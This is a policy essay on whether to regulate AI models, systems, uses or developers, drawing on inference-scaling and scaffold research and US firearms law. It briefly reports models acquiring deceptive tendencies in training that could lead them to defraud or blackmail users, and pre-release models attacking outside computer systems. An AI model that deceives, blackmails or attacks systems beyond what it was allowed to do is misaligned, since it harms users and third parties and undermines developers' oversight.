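# Regulating AI models or regulating their uses: lessons from firearms, chemicals and export controls

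## The model, the system, the use and the developer as targets of regulation

Laws on artificial intelligence differ in what they regulate. Some cover the AI model, the trained network at the core of a product such as ChatGPT. Others cover the finished product, particular uses of it such as hiring and lending, or the companies that develop the most powerful models. Legislators faced similar choices long before AI. They had to decide which part of a firearm legally counts as the gun, and whether to ban a chemical outright or only for certain uses. The choice determines who must comply, when they must do so, and what the law will miss.

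Someone types a question about a software bug into a chat window, and an AI model answers with a paragraph within seconds. A security firm connects the same model to a program that gives it a command line, a web browser and a file for notes, and that calls it repeatedly for six hours while it looks for weaknesses in a company's network. The model's weights are the same in both cases, but it can accomplish more, and could do more damage, in the second. A legislator worried about the second case could write a rule for the model, for the assembled program, for breaking into networks, or for the company that trained the model.

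### Where the model ends

Regulators have borrowed most of their definitions from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and examined more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that successive revisions made these definitions less clear. The OECD's 2024 text alone describes a model in several conflicting ways, and the OECD deliberately left liability out of its definition of a system. This does little harm in voluntary principles, but it matters once a legislature copies the wording into a statute that gives model providers and system providers different duties.

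Their own, narrow proposal defines an AI model as trained parameters and an architecture. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and the architecture specifies exactly how those numbers turn an input into an output. Together they make a working copy of the model. An AI system consists of one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the settings that connect these with any other components.

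Sun and colleagues count an element as part of the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. Weights meet both criteria. So does a fine-tuning adapter, a small set of extra trained numbers that someone attaches to a model to change its behavior. The standing instructions an operator gives a chatbot, a database the model consults and the setting that controls how random its answers are do not meet both. Safety filters are harder to classify because some are trained networks. The paper's table counts them as part of the model in some cases, while its discussion of European law places them in the system.

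On this test, the morning's and afternoon's models are identical, and only the system changed. The program that kept calling the model is a scaffold, or harness, software that calls a model repeatedly and gives it tools, memory and instructions without changing its weights. The six-hour run used far more inference compute, the computing needed to run a trained model. Developers often measure it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A configuration is the model together with its scaffold, tools, safeguards, permissions and inference budget. Sun and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for the settings that join the parts. Deployment means putting a configuration to work, whether for the public or only inside the company that built it.

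Companies use these words more loosely. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and switched to "system card" with GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind still used "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, although that document also covers safety filtering in the product.

Courts and regulators have had to distinguish AI models from the systems built on them, as two cases described by Sun and colleagues show. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. It held them at fault, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because components of the app had led the model to produce the material. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned the ChatGPT service over personal data that OpenAI had used in training. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but whatever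 the model had learned from that data may well have stayed in its weights.

### Three designs

An object-based rule applies to a thing regardless of what its holder intends to do with it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses the example of medicines, where the duties attach to the particular drug and its maker must show that it is safe enough before selling it. For AI, the thing may be the model's weights or the assembled system. Legislators who choose the weights usually use training compute to identify the models that worry them. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP).

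A use-based rule regulates a purpose or an activity. The law against drunk driving, for example, applies to drivers of any vehicle and places no duties on the vehicle's manufacturer.

A developer-based rule applies to a company because of its size or line of business. Much of the literature calls such rules "entity-based". A large bank, for example, must meet requirements that a small one does not, even if the two sell the same accounts. Ball and Ramakrishnan favor this design for the most advanced AI, partly because companies change more slowly than their models.

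Regulating use can mean two different things, as Dean Ball pointed out in May 2024 in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*. A government can write separate rules for AI in settings such as classrooms, police departments and insurance companies, or it can rely on the general law of conduct, under which fraud is illegal whether or not it involves a computer. Ball's example was a demonstration OpenAI gave that day, in which its new model guessed a researcher's emotional state through a phone camera. The European Union had just passed an AI Act that prohibited the use of AI systems to infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Software that reads a pupil's face in a classroom may therefore break the law even though a teacher may lawfully do the same, whereas a pure conduct rule would treat both alike.

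### The case for regulating use

In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) argued for use-based rules on behalf of a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. No single law governs how companies build computers, he wrote, but anyone who commits a crime with a computer is liable for it. Similarly, someone who injures another person with a hammer is liable for the injury, though no legislature has a special regime for making hammers. In 1992, American legislators promoted the internet without burdening TCP/IP, its underlying protocol. Perault concluded that rules on models strengthen the position of leading companies, because large companies can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance and start-ups cannot. He also concluded that, since fraud, discrimination and unfair trade practices are already illegal, consumers would gain more from prosecutors with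 technical training than from a statute about how engineers train networks.

Perault's employer has a financial interest in that conclusion, but the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who is outside the investment world, reached a similar one. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog (2024), he wrote that the creator of a model cannot rule out harmful use any more than the developer of a calculator or word processor can, and that liability for creators would leave such tools to big businesses with legal departments. Howard wanted new rules for AI in high-risk fields such as health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure, whereas Perault would mostly enforce existing rules.

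A more scholarly version of the argument rests on the range of tasks a general-purpose model can do, not on the fate of start-ups. A program that screens job applicants has one purpose, and a legislator can say what a fair version of it looks like. A general-purpose model may write a bedtime story, draft a contract and patch a server within an hour, which raises separate worries about unsuitable content, leaked client secrets and insecure code. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, observe that such tasks share little except the model's technical properties, such as its size and the compute used to train it, and that rules based on those properties are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Such rules also encourage evasion. When EU legislation on genetically modified crops singled out recombinant DNA technology, seed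 producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, with risks that may be as great or greater.

Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, reach the same view from building DBOT, a system of cooperating AI agents that values company shares. DBOT can give different answers about the same company on the same day, and about two-thirds of its valuations fall within roughly 7% of the average. They argue that whether this spread is tolerable depends on the job, so the rules should too. Their remedies, however, would also regulate how the system is configured. For an AI companion, they suggest age verification, limits on the relationship and detection of users in a risky state, all of which engineers would have to build into the system.

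The main complaint against use-based rules is that they cover too much. Ball's post quotes the policy analyst Sam Hammond, who held that rules on "use" or "risk" are often much broader than rules on a technology. It also quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who feared that checking everyone's use of everything would lead to universal surveillance. Mowshowitz argued that if the manufacturer deals with the rule, the user is free. A Texas bill, HB 1709, which legislators seriously considered until March 2025, partly supports the complaint. It would have required impact assessments and risk plans wherever an AI system's decisions could materially affect someone's access to work, credit or health care, and it counted small steps toward a decision as decisions. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write an assessment, because the platform's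 algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

That objection doesn't apply to general conduct law, but another does. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) compare a government that stretches old statutes to cover new technologies with a programmer who keeps patching bad code. Each patch makes the next one harder. They want Congress to rebuild the underlying law and create a new expert agency.

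### The case for rules on the model

The hammer analogy is weak in one respect, because a carpenter can see what a hammer will do. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who are critical of model-based rules, concede that some of the most worrying properties of advanced AI, such as a tendency to deceive, arise during training, and that users have little ability to detect them. If a model might defraud or blackmail the person using it, a rule addressed to that person does not help.

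Developers are in a better position than their customers to find and fix a model's flaws. They know how they trained the model and employ people who can test it. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) point out in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that developers can also change the training data or teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Their customers can do neither. If the few companies that develop models examine them, thousands of customers don't each have to repeat the work with less information. Ritchie and colleagues add, more speculatively, that if much of the economy comes to run on a handful of models, a flaw in one would spread the way trouble at a big bank does.

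Rules on uses can also come too late. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, making it an open-weight model, or a thief copies them, anyone with enough hardware can run and alter the model, and nobody can recall the copies as a drug company recalls a bad batch. Punishing misuse afterward is a poor remedy if the misuse is a catastrophe. Wang and colleagues accept this, although they prefer rules on uses. They would allow rules aimed at a technology when technology-neutral rules are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the costs. They give nuclear safety as an example of a field that needs such rules. Harm can also occur before a model has any customers. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, describe how models under test in the summer of 2026 attacked outside computer systems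 before their developers had released them.

Britain's experience suggests that a government cannot keep to a purely use-based approach indefinitely. In 2022 ministers said the country should regulate the use of AI "rather than the technology itself" and left the work to existing regulators. They repeated this position in March 2023, after ChatGPT had appeared. By February 2024 the same government expected that every country would eventually want binding requirements on the design and development of highly capable systems. Labour promised such rules before winning that year's election, but had not delivered them when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in mid-2025.

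Ritchie and colleagues see no need to choose a single stage. In aviation, for example, the manufacturer has to meet design standards, the airline has to maintain the plane, and the pilot has to fly it competently. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, reaches a similar division of labor by starting from the industries that apply AI. She considers the risks there as important to manage as those of the most advanced models, and thinks developers cannot be expected to manage them alone.

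Rules on models can miss gains in capability, because scaffolds and inference compute can raise what a system does without changing the model that the rule describes. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, yet it could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Testing before release has the same problem. A commentator in Fortune (2026) asked how anyone could predict what a system will do with a tool that did not exist when the regulator certified the system.

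### Four questions

Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models. One is a highly capable agent that has no dangerous biological knowledge, and the other is much weaker but has some of that knowledge. Each might pass inspection on its own, but connecting them creates the serious risk.

American product liability law addresses this problem for physical goods through the component parts doctrine. As Wang and colleagues summarize it, the supplier of a part is liable only if the part was defective, if the integration made it defective, or if the supplier participated substantially in the integration. The doctrine depends on a court being able to distinguish the part from the product. Fine-tuning makes that harder because it changes the model itself. A scaffold leaves the weights unchanged, so a court could easily identify them, but the ability to break into a network may exist only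 when the model and scaffold are combined.

Sun and colleagues ask that legal definitions make clear what the law regulates, which actor is responsible, and how a modification sets off duties. With the problem of combination added, that makes four questions for any law on guns, chemicals, exports or AI:

1. What is the regulated thing: a component, an assembled product, an activity or a company?
2. What triggers the duty? It might be manufacture, sale, a numerical threshold or a known purpose.
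3. Who bears it: the maker, the seller, the person who puts the parts together or the user?
4. What happens when someone combines lawful parts into something dangerous?

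## How much scaffolds and inference compute change what one model can do

Combining lawful parts is a significant problem for AI law because a model's abilities can depend on the product that uses it. Researchers have tested this by keeping a model's weights fixed while changing the scaffold around it or the number of tokens it can use. These changes make almost no difference on some tasks, but on others, including hacking, they can determine whether the model succeeds at all.

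### Long attempts and many attempts

A user who wants more from a model without retraining it can run one long attempt or many separate ones. In a long attempt, the model runs a command, reads the result, notices a mistake and tries something else. Every step uses tokens, so a cap on tokens limits how far the work can go. With separate attempts, several copies of the model start from scratch, and the user then needs a way to pick the best answer, such as a vote among the copies, another model acting as judge, or a test that only a correct answer passes.

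Running a model many times can make a rare success likely. If a model solves a problem one time in twenty and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. This helps only a user who can recognize the success. Success is obvious when a program breaks into a server, but telling a good diagnosis from a bad one may be nearly as hard as making the diagnosis.

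*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much repeated attempts alone should improve results on tasks that are scored on a scale rather than marked right or wrong. The best of n attempts beats the best of m other attempts with probability n/(n+m), since each attempt is equally likely to be the best overall. On the Elo scale, which chess players use to convert win rates into ratings, this is a lead of 400 × log10(n/m) points, so making ten times as many attempts adds 400 points.

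The team compared this yardstick with four AI agents, models that act through tools in repeated steps, on fourteen open-ended problems. At first, several agents gained faster than repetition would because they could build on their earlier work. By 100 million tokens, all four had fallen behind the yardstick. On a packing puzzle, one agent fell behind at 38 million tokens. Splitting its 100 million tokens into three sessions beat one long session by 264 points (winning about 82% of comparisons) and ten short sessions by 355 points (about 89%). Two users with the same model and budget can thus get quite different results.

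A scaffold gives the model its tools and notes, starts new attempts and collects the answers. It also manages the context window, the limit on how much text a model can read at once. When a long attempt fills the window, the scaffold can replace the earlier steps with a summary so the model can continue. A large token budget helps little without a scaffold that can use it, so the two are hard to separate in practice.

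### The AI Security Institute's measurements

Evaluators usually stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens, which keeps tests cheap and comparable. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *More compute, more capability*, which traces how scores rise as that limit increases, an effect that tests with a single fixed limit miss. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the study's technical design.

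They ran six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). All six used the same simple scaffold, with caps of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. Each model attempted every task ten times, and in half of those attempts the scaffold reported whether its answers were correct. The team added results from AISI's own hacking tests. These were 71 short exercises, which ten models attempted with up to 50 million tokens, and a simulated attack on a corporate network, which five models attempted with up to 100 million. The newest model was from April 2026.

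AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, found that each doubling of the token budget in the short hacking exercises added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Models solved around 8% of the tasks, about six in all, only once they had 10 million tokens or more, and some of those took up to 50 million. An evaluator who stopped earlier would have recorded these tasks as ones the models could not solve. The paper put the average cost of an attempt with a 50-million-token limit at about $10, and the highest below $60.

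AISI also measures ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the most capable models, the horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that the longest task in the suite took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more. Without the 2.5-million-token cap, models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the 14-hour figure is extrapolated from a fitted curve and needs some caution. There is less doubt that the horizon rises with more tokens, because one recent model's went from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours, well within the range of the tasks.

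Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that even in the successful attempts that used the fewest tokens, agents needed thousands for a task that takes a person a minute and millions for one that takes an hour. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. It also makes progress look slower, because newer models make better use of a large token budget. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

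The simulated network attack, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take an expert roughly 20 hours. No model AISI tested finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. In an earlier comparison of seven models on two such simulations, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill. The choice of model also made a large difference. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. The simulated networks had no active defenders and the models started with access to them, so a real company would be harder to attack.

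The results varied more outside hacking. The table shows the six models' average gain when McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from the top of its usual range.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
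| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the token budgets were already large. AISI reports that performance on these benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 and 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath result is based on only twelve problems.

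HealthBench is the real exception, because scores hardly moved when the budget grew more than 600-fold. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and a model cannot check medical advice that way. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget among ten separate attempts, the share of cases with at least one above-median answer rose from 50% to 78%, but a user would have needed a way to pick out the better answers. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath three of them did slightly worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

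### Ord's argument about training thresholds

These results are directly relevant to laws that use training compute to identify the most capable models. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing thresholds and reports that none of them attaches a duty to inference.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, had described the problem in February 2025. His essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), offers a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

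effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, below both the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and California's of 10^26. A user then runs it with 10,000 times the normal inference compute, an increase of four orders of magnitude. If each order of magnitude of inference compute improves performance as much as 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute, the model would perform roughly like one trained with 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both thresholds.

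Counting inference compute toward the threshold would not easily solve this. Ord wrote that training thresholds aim at "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects", whereas the amount of inference depends on what each user does with the model. An object-based rule that counted inference would therefore have to be partly use-based.

Cost limits who could exploit the gap. A company with millions of customers cannot spend 10,000 times the normal amount on every request, but someone with a single target might. Ord applied this to model theft in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025, revised in October). A thief who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon needs high performance on only a few tasks, so inference scaling increases the number of models worth stealing for that purpose.

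The revision was otherwise more cautious. In February Ord wrote of "breaking" the strategy of governing AI through compute thresholds, but in October he wrote that inference scaling would "complicate" it. He acknowledged that gains often level off after inference compute grows by a few orders of magnitude, which puts his 10,000-fold example near the limit of current methods. Heavily trained models also benefit from extra inference, and he expected the most capable ones to keep relying on large amounts of compute.

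### A reply from benchmark data

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested the argument against public benchmark results in August 2026. He did the work as a fellow at MIRI, a research institute whose proposed international agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. In every half-year of model releases he examined, scores rose as models used more inference tokens, then flattened. Models with more training compute also scored higher at every inference budget. He concluded that the amount of training limits what inference can achieve, and that training thresholds remain useful.

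Ruiloba Portilla also estimated how much inference it takes to replace training. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. He gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a 25-fold gap, but 1.6 million is only 14.4 times 111,300, a difference of about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

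The correction strengthens Ord's case. At 1.4, the trade-off would match his rule of thumb almost exactly, since he assumed that each order of magnitude of inference replaces 0.7 of an order of training, and 1 divided by 0.7 is 1.43. At 1.16, each order of inference replaces about 0.86 of an order of training, more than Ord assumed. Both numbers are imprecise because Ruiloba Portilla sorted the models into bands half an order of magnitude wide, and the training compute of most closed models is an estimate. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of computing, because a larger model usually does more arithmetic per token.

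His evidence covers a narrower range than AISI's. The dataset gives one total of output tokens for each model and benchmark, so the 1.6 million tokens appear to cover all the questions in a benchmark. AISI's models could use 50 million tokens on one attempt at one hacking task. The four benchmarks behind his main charts test question answering and reading, not long work with tools, and he left repeated attempts for future study. A plateau on science questions is therefore weak evidence of where performance would level off on a task like breaking into a network.

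Even on the hacking tasks, returns diminish. If every doubling of the token budget adds the same number of points, each additional token adds less than the one before. The disagreement with Ord is therefore mostly about how far the curve continues and whether that matters. Better-trained models may stay ahead at every budget while weaker ones still become dangerous. For a legislator worried about a particular level of hacking skill, a model below the threshold is a concern if it can reach that level with 14 times the tokens, even though a larger model needs fewer.

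Ruiloba Portilla found another part of Ord's argument harder to dismiss. A developer could use expensive inference to produce high-quality training data, train a new model on it, and repeat the process. The gains would then end up in the weights.

### What a scaffold adds

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) tested how much of a scaffold's benefit can end up in a model's weights. The scaffold called a small open-weight model, with 1.7 billion parameters, 85 times, first for independent solutions to a mathematics problem and then to merge those into better ones. This reached 43.6% accuracy on competition problems. When the researchers trained the same model on records of these runs and tested it without the scaffold, its accuracy leveled off near 36%. A model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap.

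They also proved that in some cases the gap is unavoidable. For example, suppose a model can determine only whether a road directly joins two towns on a map. A scaffold can keep a list of the towns it has reached, make trivial queries to the model about their neighbors, and continue until it determines whether any route leads to the destination. A network with a fixed number of layers cannot answer the whole question in one pass for every map, even with a very short chain of written reasoning. The proof assumes that the class NL does not lie within the class TC0, a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. An evaluator who tests only the bare model could therefore miss an ability that requires only a loop and a list to add.

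A model can also improve its own scaffold. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the weights of three models fixed and had each one study its failures, propose small changes to its instructions and tools, and test them. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, MiniMax M2.5 went from solving 40.5% to 61.9% of the tasks whose records it had not seen. Scores rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the procedure kept a change only if it did not lower the score on those same unseen tasks. Still, the gains required no retraining and no engineer to redesign the software around the model.

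Comparisons of finished scaffolds give mixed results. *DeltaScience* (2026) reports that on a set of scientific problems, changing the scaffold around one model raised the score by 11.0 points, while changing the model within a scaffold raised it by 5.1 and 6.0 points. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a preregistered experiment in which the choice of scaffold changed one model's score by up to 28 points.

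Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, found much less benefit from elaborate scaffolds. They gave agents 24 hours on each of 30 machine-learning competitions and ranked the results against human entrants. With the model GLM 5.2, one continuous session with a few basic tools earned a medal in 62.5% of the competitions. They also tested published scaffolds that use search procedures and teams of agents, and the best of these earned a medal in 47.1%. With a smaller model, one elaborate scaffold scored higher than the simple setup, but the difference was within the margin of error.

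Other data also suggest that the model matters more than the scaffold. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) attributes 81% of the differences in coding agents' ability to the model, 14% to the scaffold and 5% to the pairing of the two. The study covered only ten models and ten scaffolds, so the scaffold's share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) notes that on another benchmark, scores differed by 4.9 points across five scaffolds around one model and by 16.8 points across twelve models in one scaffold. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) finds that, across many benchmarks, the range between models is 5.2 times as wide as the range between scaffolds.

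Such ratios depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers compare. Twelve models of very different strength will differ more than five competently built scaffolds, but two similar models may differ less than a good scaffold and a poor one. Nearly all these studies also compare one working scaffold with another, so they don't measure the effect of giving tools to a model that had none. Brilliantov and colleagues measured their largest improvement when they replaced a model's chat window with a command line and access to files. The same change allows a model that could only answer questions about a bug to search a company's network for weaknesses.

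Strong models seem to need less help with planning but still depend on access and information. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) varied how much a scaffold told models about the available tools in a simulated household. More information raised success rates, especially for more capable models. Models also did better when they were trained with the informative scaffold than when they received it only after training. When developers train a model with its scaffold, it is harder to treat the scaffold as an accessory that someone else adds later.

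### A curve instead of a number

A model's capability varies with the tools and inference compute it is given, and a test score measures it in only one setup. A law whose duties begin when a model "can" carry out a cyberattack therefore has to specify the tools and the token budget. Otherwise, a developer could avoid those duties by testing with a small budget. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. Ord suggests judging models by tests that assume a large inference budget.

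The model still limits how much extra inference compute can improve performance. GPT-4o did not get far into AISI's simulated network with 10 million tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues found that no budget they tried greatly improved performance on a medical question in one long attempt. Rules on weights are therefore still of some use. Training compute remains a rough guide to which models perform best for a given amount of inference compute, but a poor guide to whether a particular model, in a particular configuration, has passed a fixed level of danger.

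Responsibility is harder to assign because whoever raises the token budget or adds the tools often didn't train the model. When customers reach a model through its developer's servers, the developer can count and cap their tokens, and can retest the model as scaffolds improve. With an open-weight model, users set their own budgets. A test before release is then the developer's last chance to find out what the model can do, and a test with a small token budget would understate what the users with the most money could get from it.

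## Firearms: receivers, kits and conversion parts

Gun owners can swap barrels, stocks and triggers, and parts that anyone may sell can be combined into a weapon that almost nobody may own. United States law mostly handles this by treating one part as if it were the whole gun. The Gun Control Act of 1968, the main federal law on gun sales, defines "firearm" to include both a complete weapon and its frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism. Federal law lets a shop mail someone a barrel or a magazine without a background check, but a shop that sells a bare receiver must treat it as a gun.

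### One part stands for the whole gun

A 1938 statute covered "any part or parts" of a weapon. A Senate committee concluded in 1968 that controls on every small part were impractical, and Congress narrowed the definition of a firearm. Businesses that make, import or deal in firearms must now hold a federal license, keep records of their sales and run background checks on private buyers. Makers and importers must also put a serial number on the frame or receiver.

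The serial number makes tracing possible. Police who find a gun at a crime scene send its number to the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). ATF asks the manufacturer where the gun went, then follows the sales records to the dealer and the first buyer.

Congress left the words "frame" and "receiver" undefined. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), a U.S. Supreme Court case about unfinished guns, Justice Neil Gorsuch presumed that Congress chose these parts for their special role in building a firearm. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, reasoned that every gun must have a frame or receiver because no weapon can fire without a firing mechanism and a way to seal the chamber. The receiver is also a convenient place to attach records, because one number identifies one gun and an owner who replaces a worn barrel usually keeps the receiver. It helped that few people in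 1968 could make a gun at home, because the equipment cost too much. None of these reasons depends on how dangerous the receiver is, and it cannot fire a shot by itself.

The definition of a receiver has to be updated as gun designs change. ATF's 1968 regulation defined it as the part that houses the hammer, the bolt or breechblock, and the firing mechanism. On some popular rifles, including the AR-15, these components are split between two housings. ATF's 2022 rule therefore covers parts that house only some of them.

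### Rules on people and on crimes

The Gun Control Act also regulates people and what they do with guns. Section 922(g) bars several groups from possessing any firearm, including people with felony convictions and fugitives. Section 924(c) adds prison time for anyone who uses or carries a firearm during a violent or drug-trafficking crime, or possesses one to further such a crime. The minimum is generally five years, but thirty if the weapon is a machine gun.

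The restriction on buyers with felony convictions and the extra penalty for armed crime both depend on how the law defines a firearm. Dealers identify and turn away these buyers through a background check, which the law requires only for a "firearm", so the seller of an unregulated kit may never learn who the buyer is. The extra penalty doesn't depend on a dealer's check, but it applies only after someone has committed a crime, and its length varies with the type of gun.

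Thomas argued that such provisions make little sense if a box of parts can be a firearm. Gorsuch replied that someone might buy a kit to assemble for a planned robbery. He added that the Act already treats a silencer as a firearm, even though it cannot be "unloaded" for transport, as another section requires.

### Conversion parts

For machine guns, Congress chose broader wording. The National Firearms Act of 1934 set up a registry for certain weapons, which the Federal Register (2026) lists as including machine guns, silencers and rifles with barrels shorter than 16 inches. The Act defines a machine gun as a weapon that automatically fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". The definition also includes the frame or receiver of such a weapon, and then reaches three groups of parts:

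- a single part designed and intended "solely and exclusively" for converting a weapon into a machine gun;
- a combination of parts designed and intended for that conversion;
- any combination of parts from which a machine gun can be assembled, if one person possesses or controls them all.

A conversion device is therefore legally a machine gun even if its owner has no gun to fit it to. The words "solely and exclusively" protect the maker of an ordinary spring or pin that also fits a machine gun. But if someone has a complete set of parts, the designer's purpose does not matter. Congress accepted this broad definition for a class of weapon that it has almost entirely closed to civilians, who may not own a machine gun made after May 1986.

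### A kit with a lawful use

The definition of a short-barreled rifle contains no reference to combinations of parts, and that omission became important in *United States v. Thompson/Center Arms* (1992). The company made a single-shot pistol and, briefly in 1985, a kit that could turn it into a rifle. An owner who added the kit's stock and long barrel had an ordinary rifle, but one who added the stock and kept the pistol's barrel had a short-barreled rifle, which was subject to tax and registration under the National Firearms Act. ATF told the company that the pistol and kit together already counted as a short-barreled rifle. Thompson/Center paid the $200 tax on one set and sued for a refund.

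The company won by five votes to four, without a majority opinion. Justice David Souter, writing for three justices, agreed with the government that a company can "make" a weapon without assembling it. If a package of parts could only be used to build a short-barreled rifle, selling it unassembled would not avoid the tax. But this kit had an obvious lawful use, and Souter found the statute ambiguous about such kits. Because violating the tax provisions was also a crime, he applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve an ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor.

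Justices Antonin Scalia and Thomas agreed with the result but not with Souter's reasoning. They pointed to the "combination of parts" wording that Congress had used for machine guns but not for short-barreled rifles. The four dissenters, led by Justice Byron White, thought it was enough that the package contained everything needed for the regulated weapon and that a buyer could assemble it in minutes.

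Under Souter's approach, sellers have a simple defense if they include a part that makes a lawful assembly possible. The approach also protects customers who want only the lawful version. Responsibility then falls on whoever assembles the parts, since anyone who built the short-barreled rifle without paying the tax would still have broken the law.

### An accessory that changes the rate of fire

A bump stock is an accessory that lets a semiautomatic rifle fire at close to the speed of a machine gun. After a gunman used rifles fitted with bump stocks to kill dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, ATF reversed its position and classified the devices as machine guns. In *Garland v. Cargill*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) held that the agency had exceeded its authority.

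Thomas wrote the opinion for the six-to-three majority. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2024), the opinion rests on two grounds. First, the rifle fires only one shot for each "function of the trigger", because the trigger has to reset before the next shot. Second, it does not fire "automatically", because the shooter must keep up forward pressure with the other hand.

The Trace (2024), a news outlet that covers gun violence, reported that the justices in *Garland v. Cargill* disagreed mainly about whether the statute concerns the shooter's pull of the trigger or the mechanism inside the gun. In a dissent joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that it concerns the shooter's pull. She reasoned that the weapon is a machine gun because one pull starts continuous fire, and wrote that "this is not a hard case". Verdict's *Why the Supreme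 Court's Decision in Garland v. Cargill* (2024) also criticizes the majority, for reading "function" to mean "reset".

In a concurring opinion, Justice Samuel Alito acknowledged the carnage that bump stocks had caused but said Congress would have to amend the law to ban them, ABA Journal reported. Congress had defined machine guns by their mechanism, and an inventor had found another way to achieve nearly the same effect. A limit on the rate of fire would have covered bump stocks, but it would have raised another difficulty, because a semiautomatic rifle's rate of fire also depends on the shooter.

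### Unfinished guns and the "readily converted" test

The receiver rule was based on the assumption that receivers would be made in factories. Cheap equipment and 3D printing weakened that assumption, and companies began to sell nearly complete receivers and full kits of gun parts for buyers to finish at home. Many sellers maintained that these products were not firearms, so they ran no background checks and added no serial numbers. Police submitted about 1,600 of these "ghost guns" for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021, according to figures the government gave the U.S. Supreme Court. The government described efforts to trace their owners as "almost entirely futile". The figures cover guns that police recovered and reported, so some of the increase may come from better reporting.

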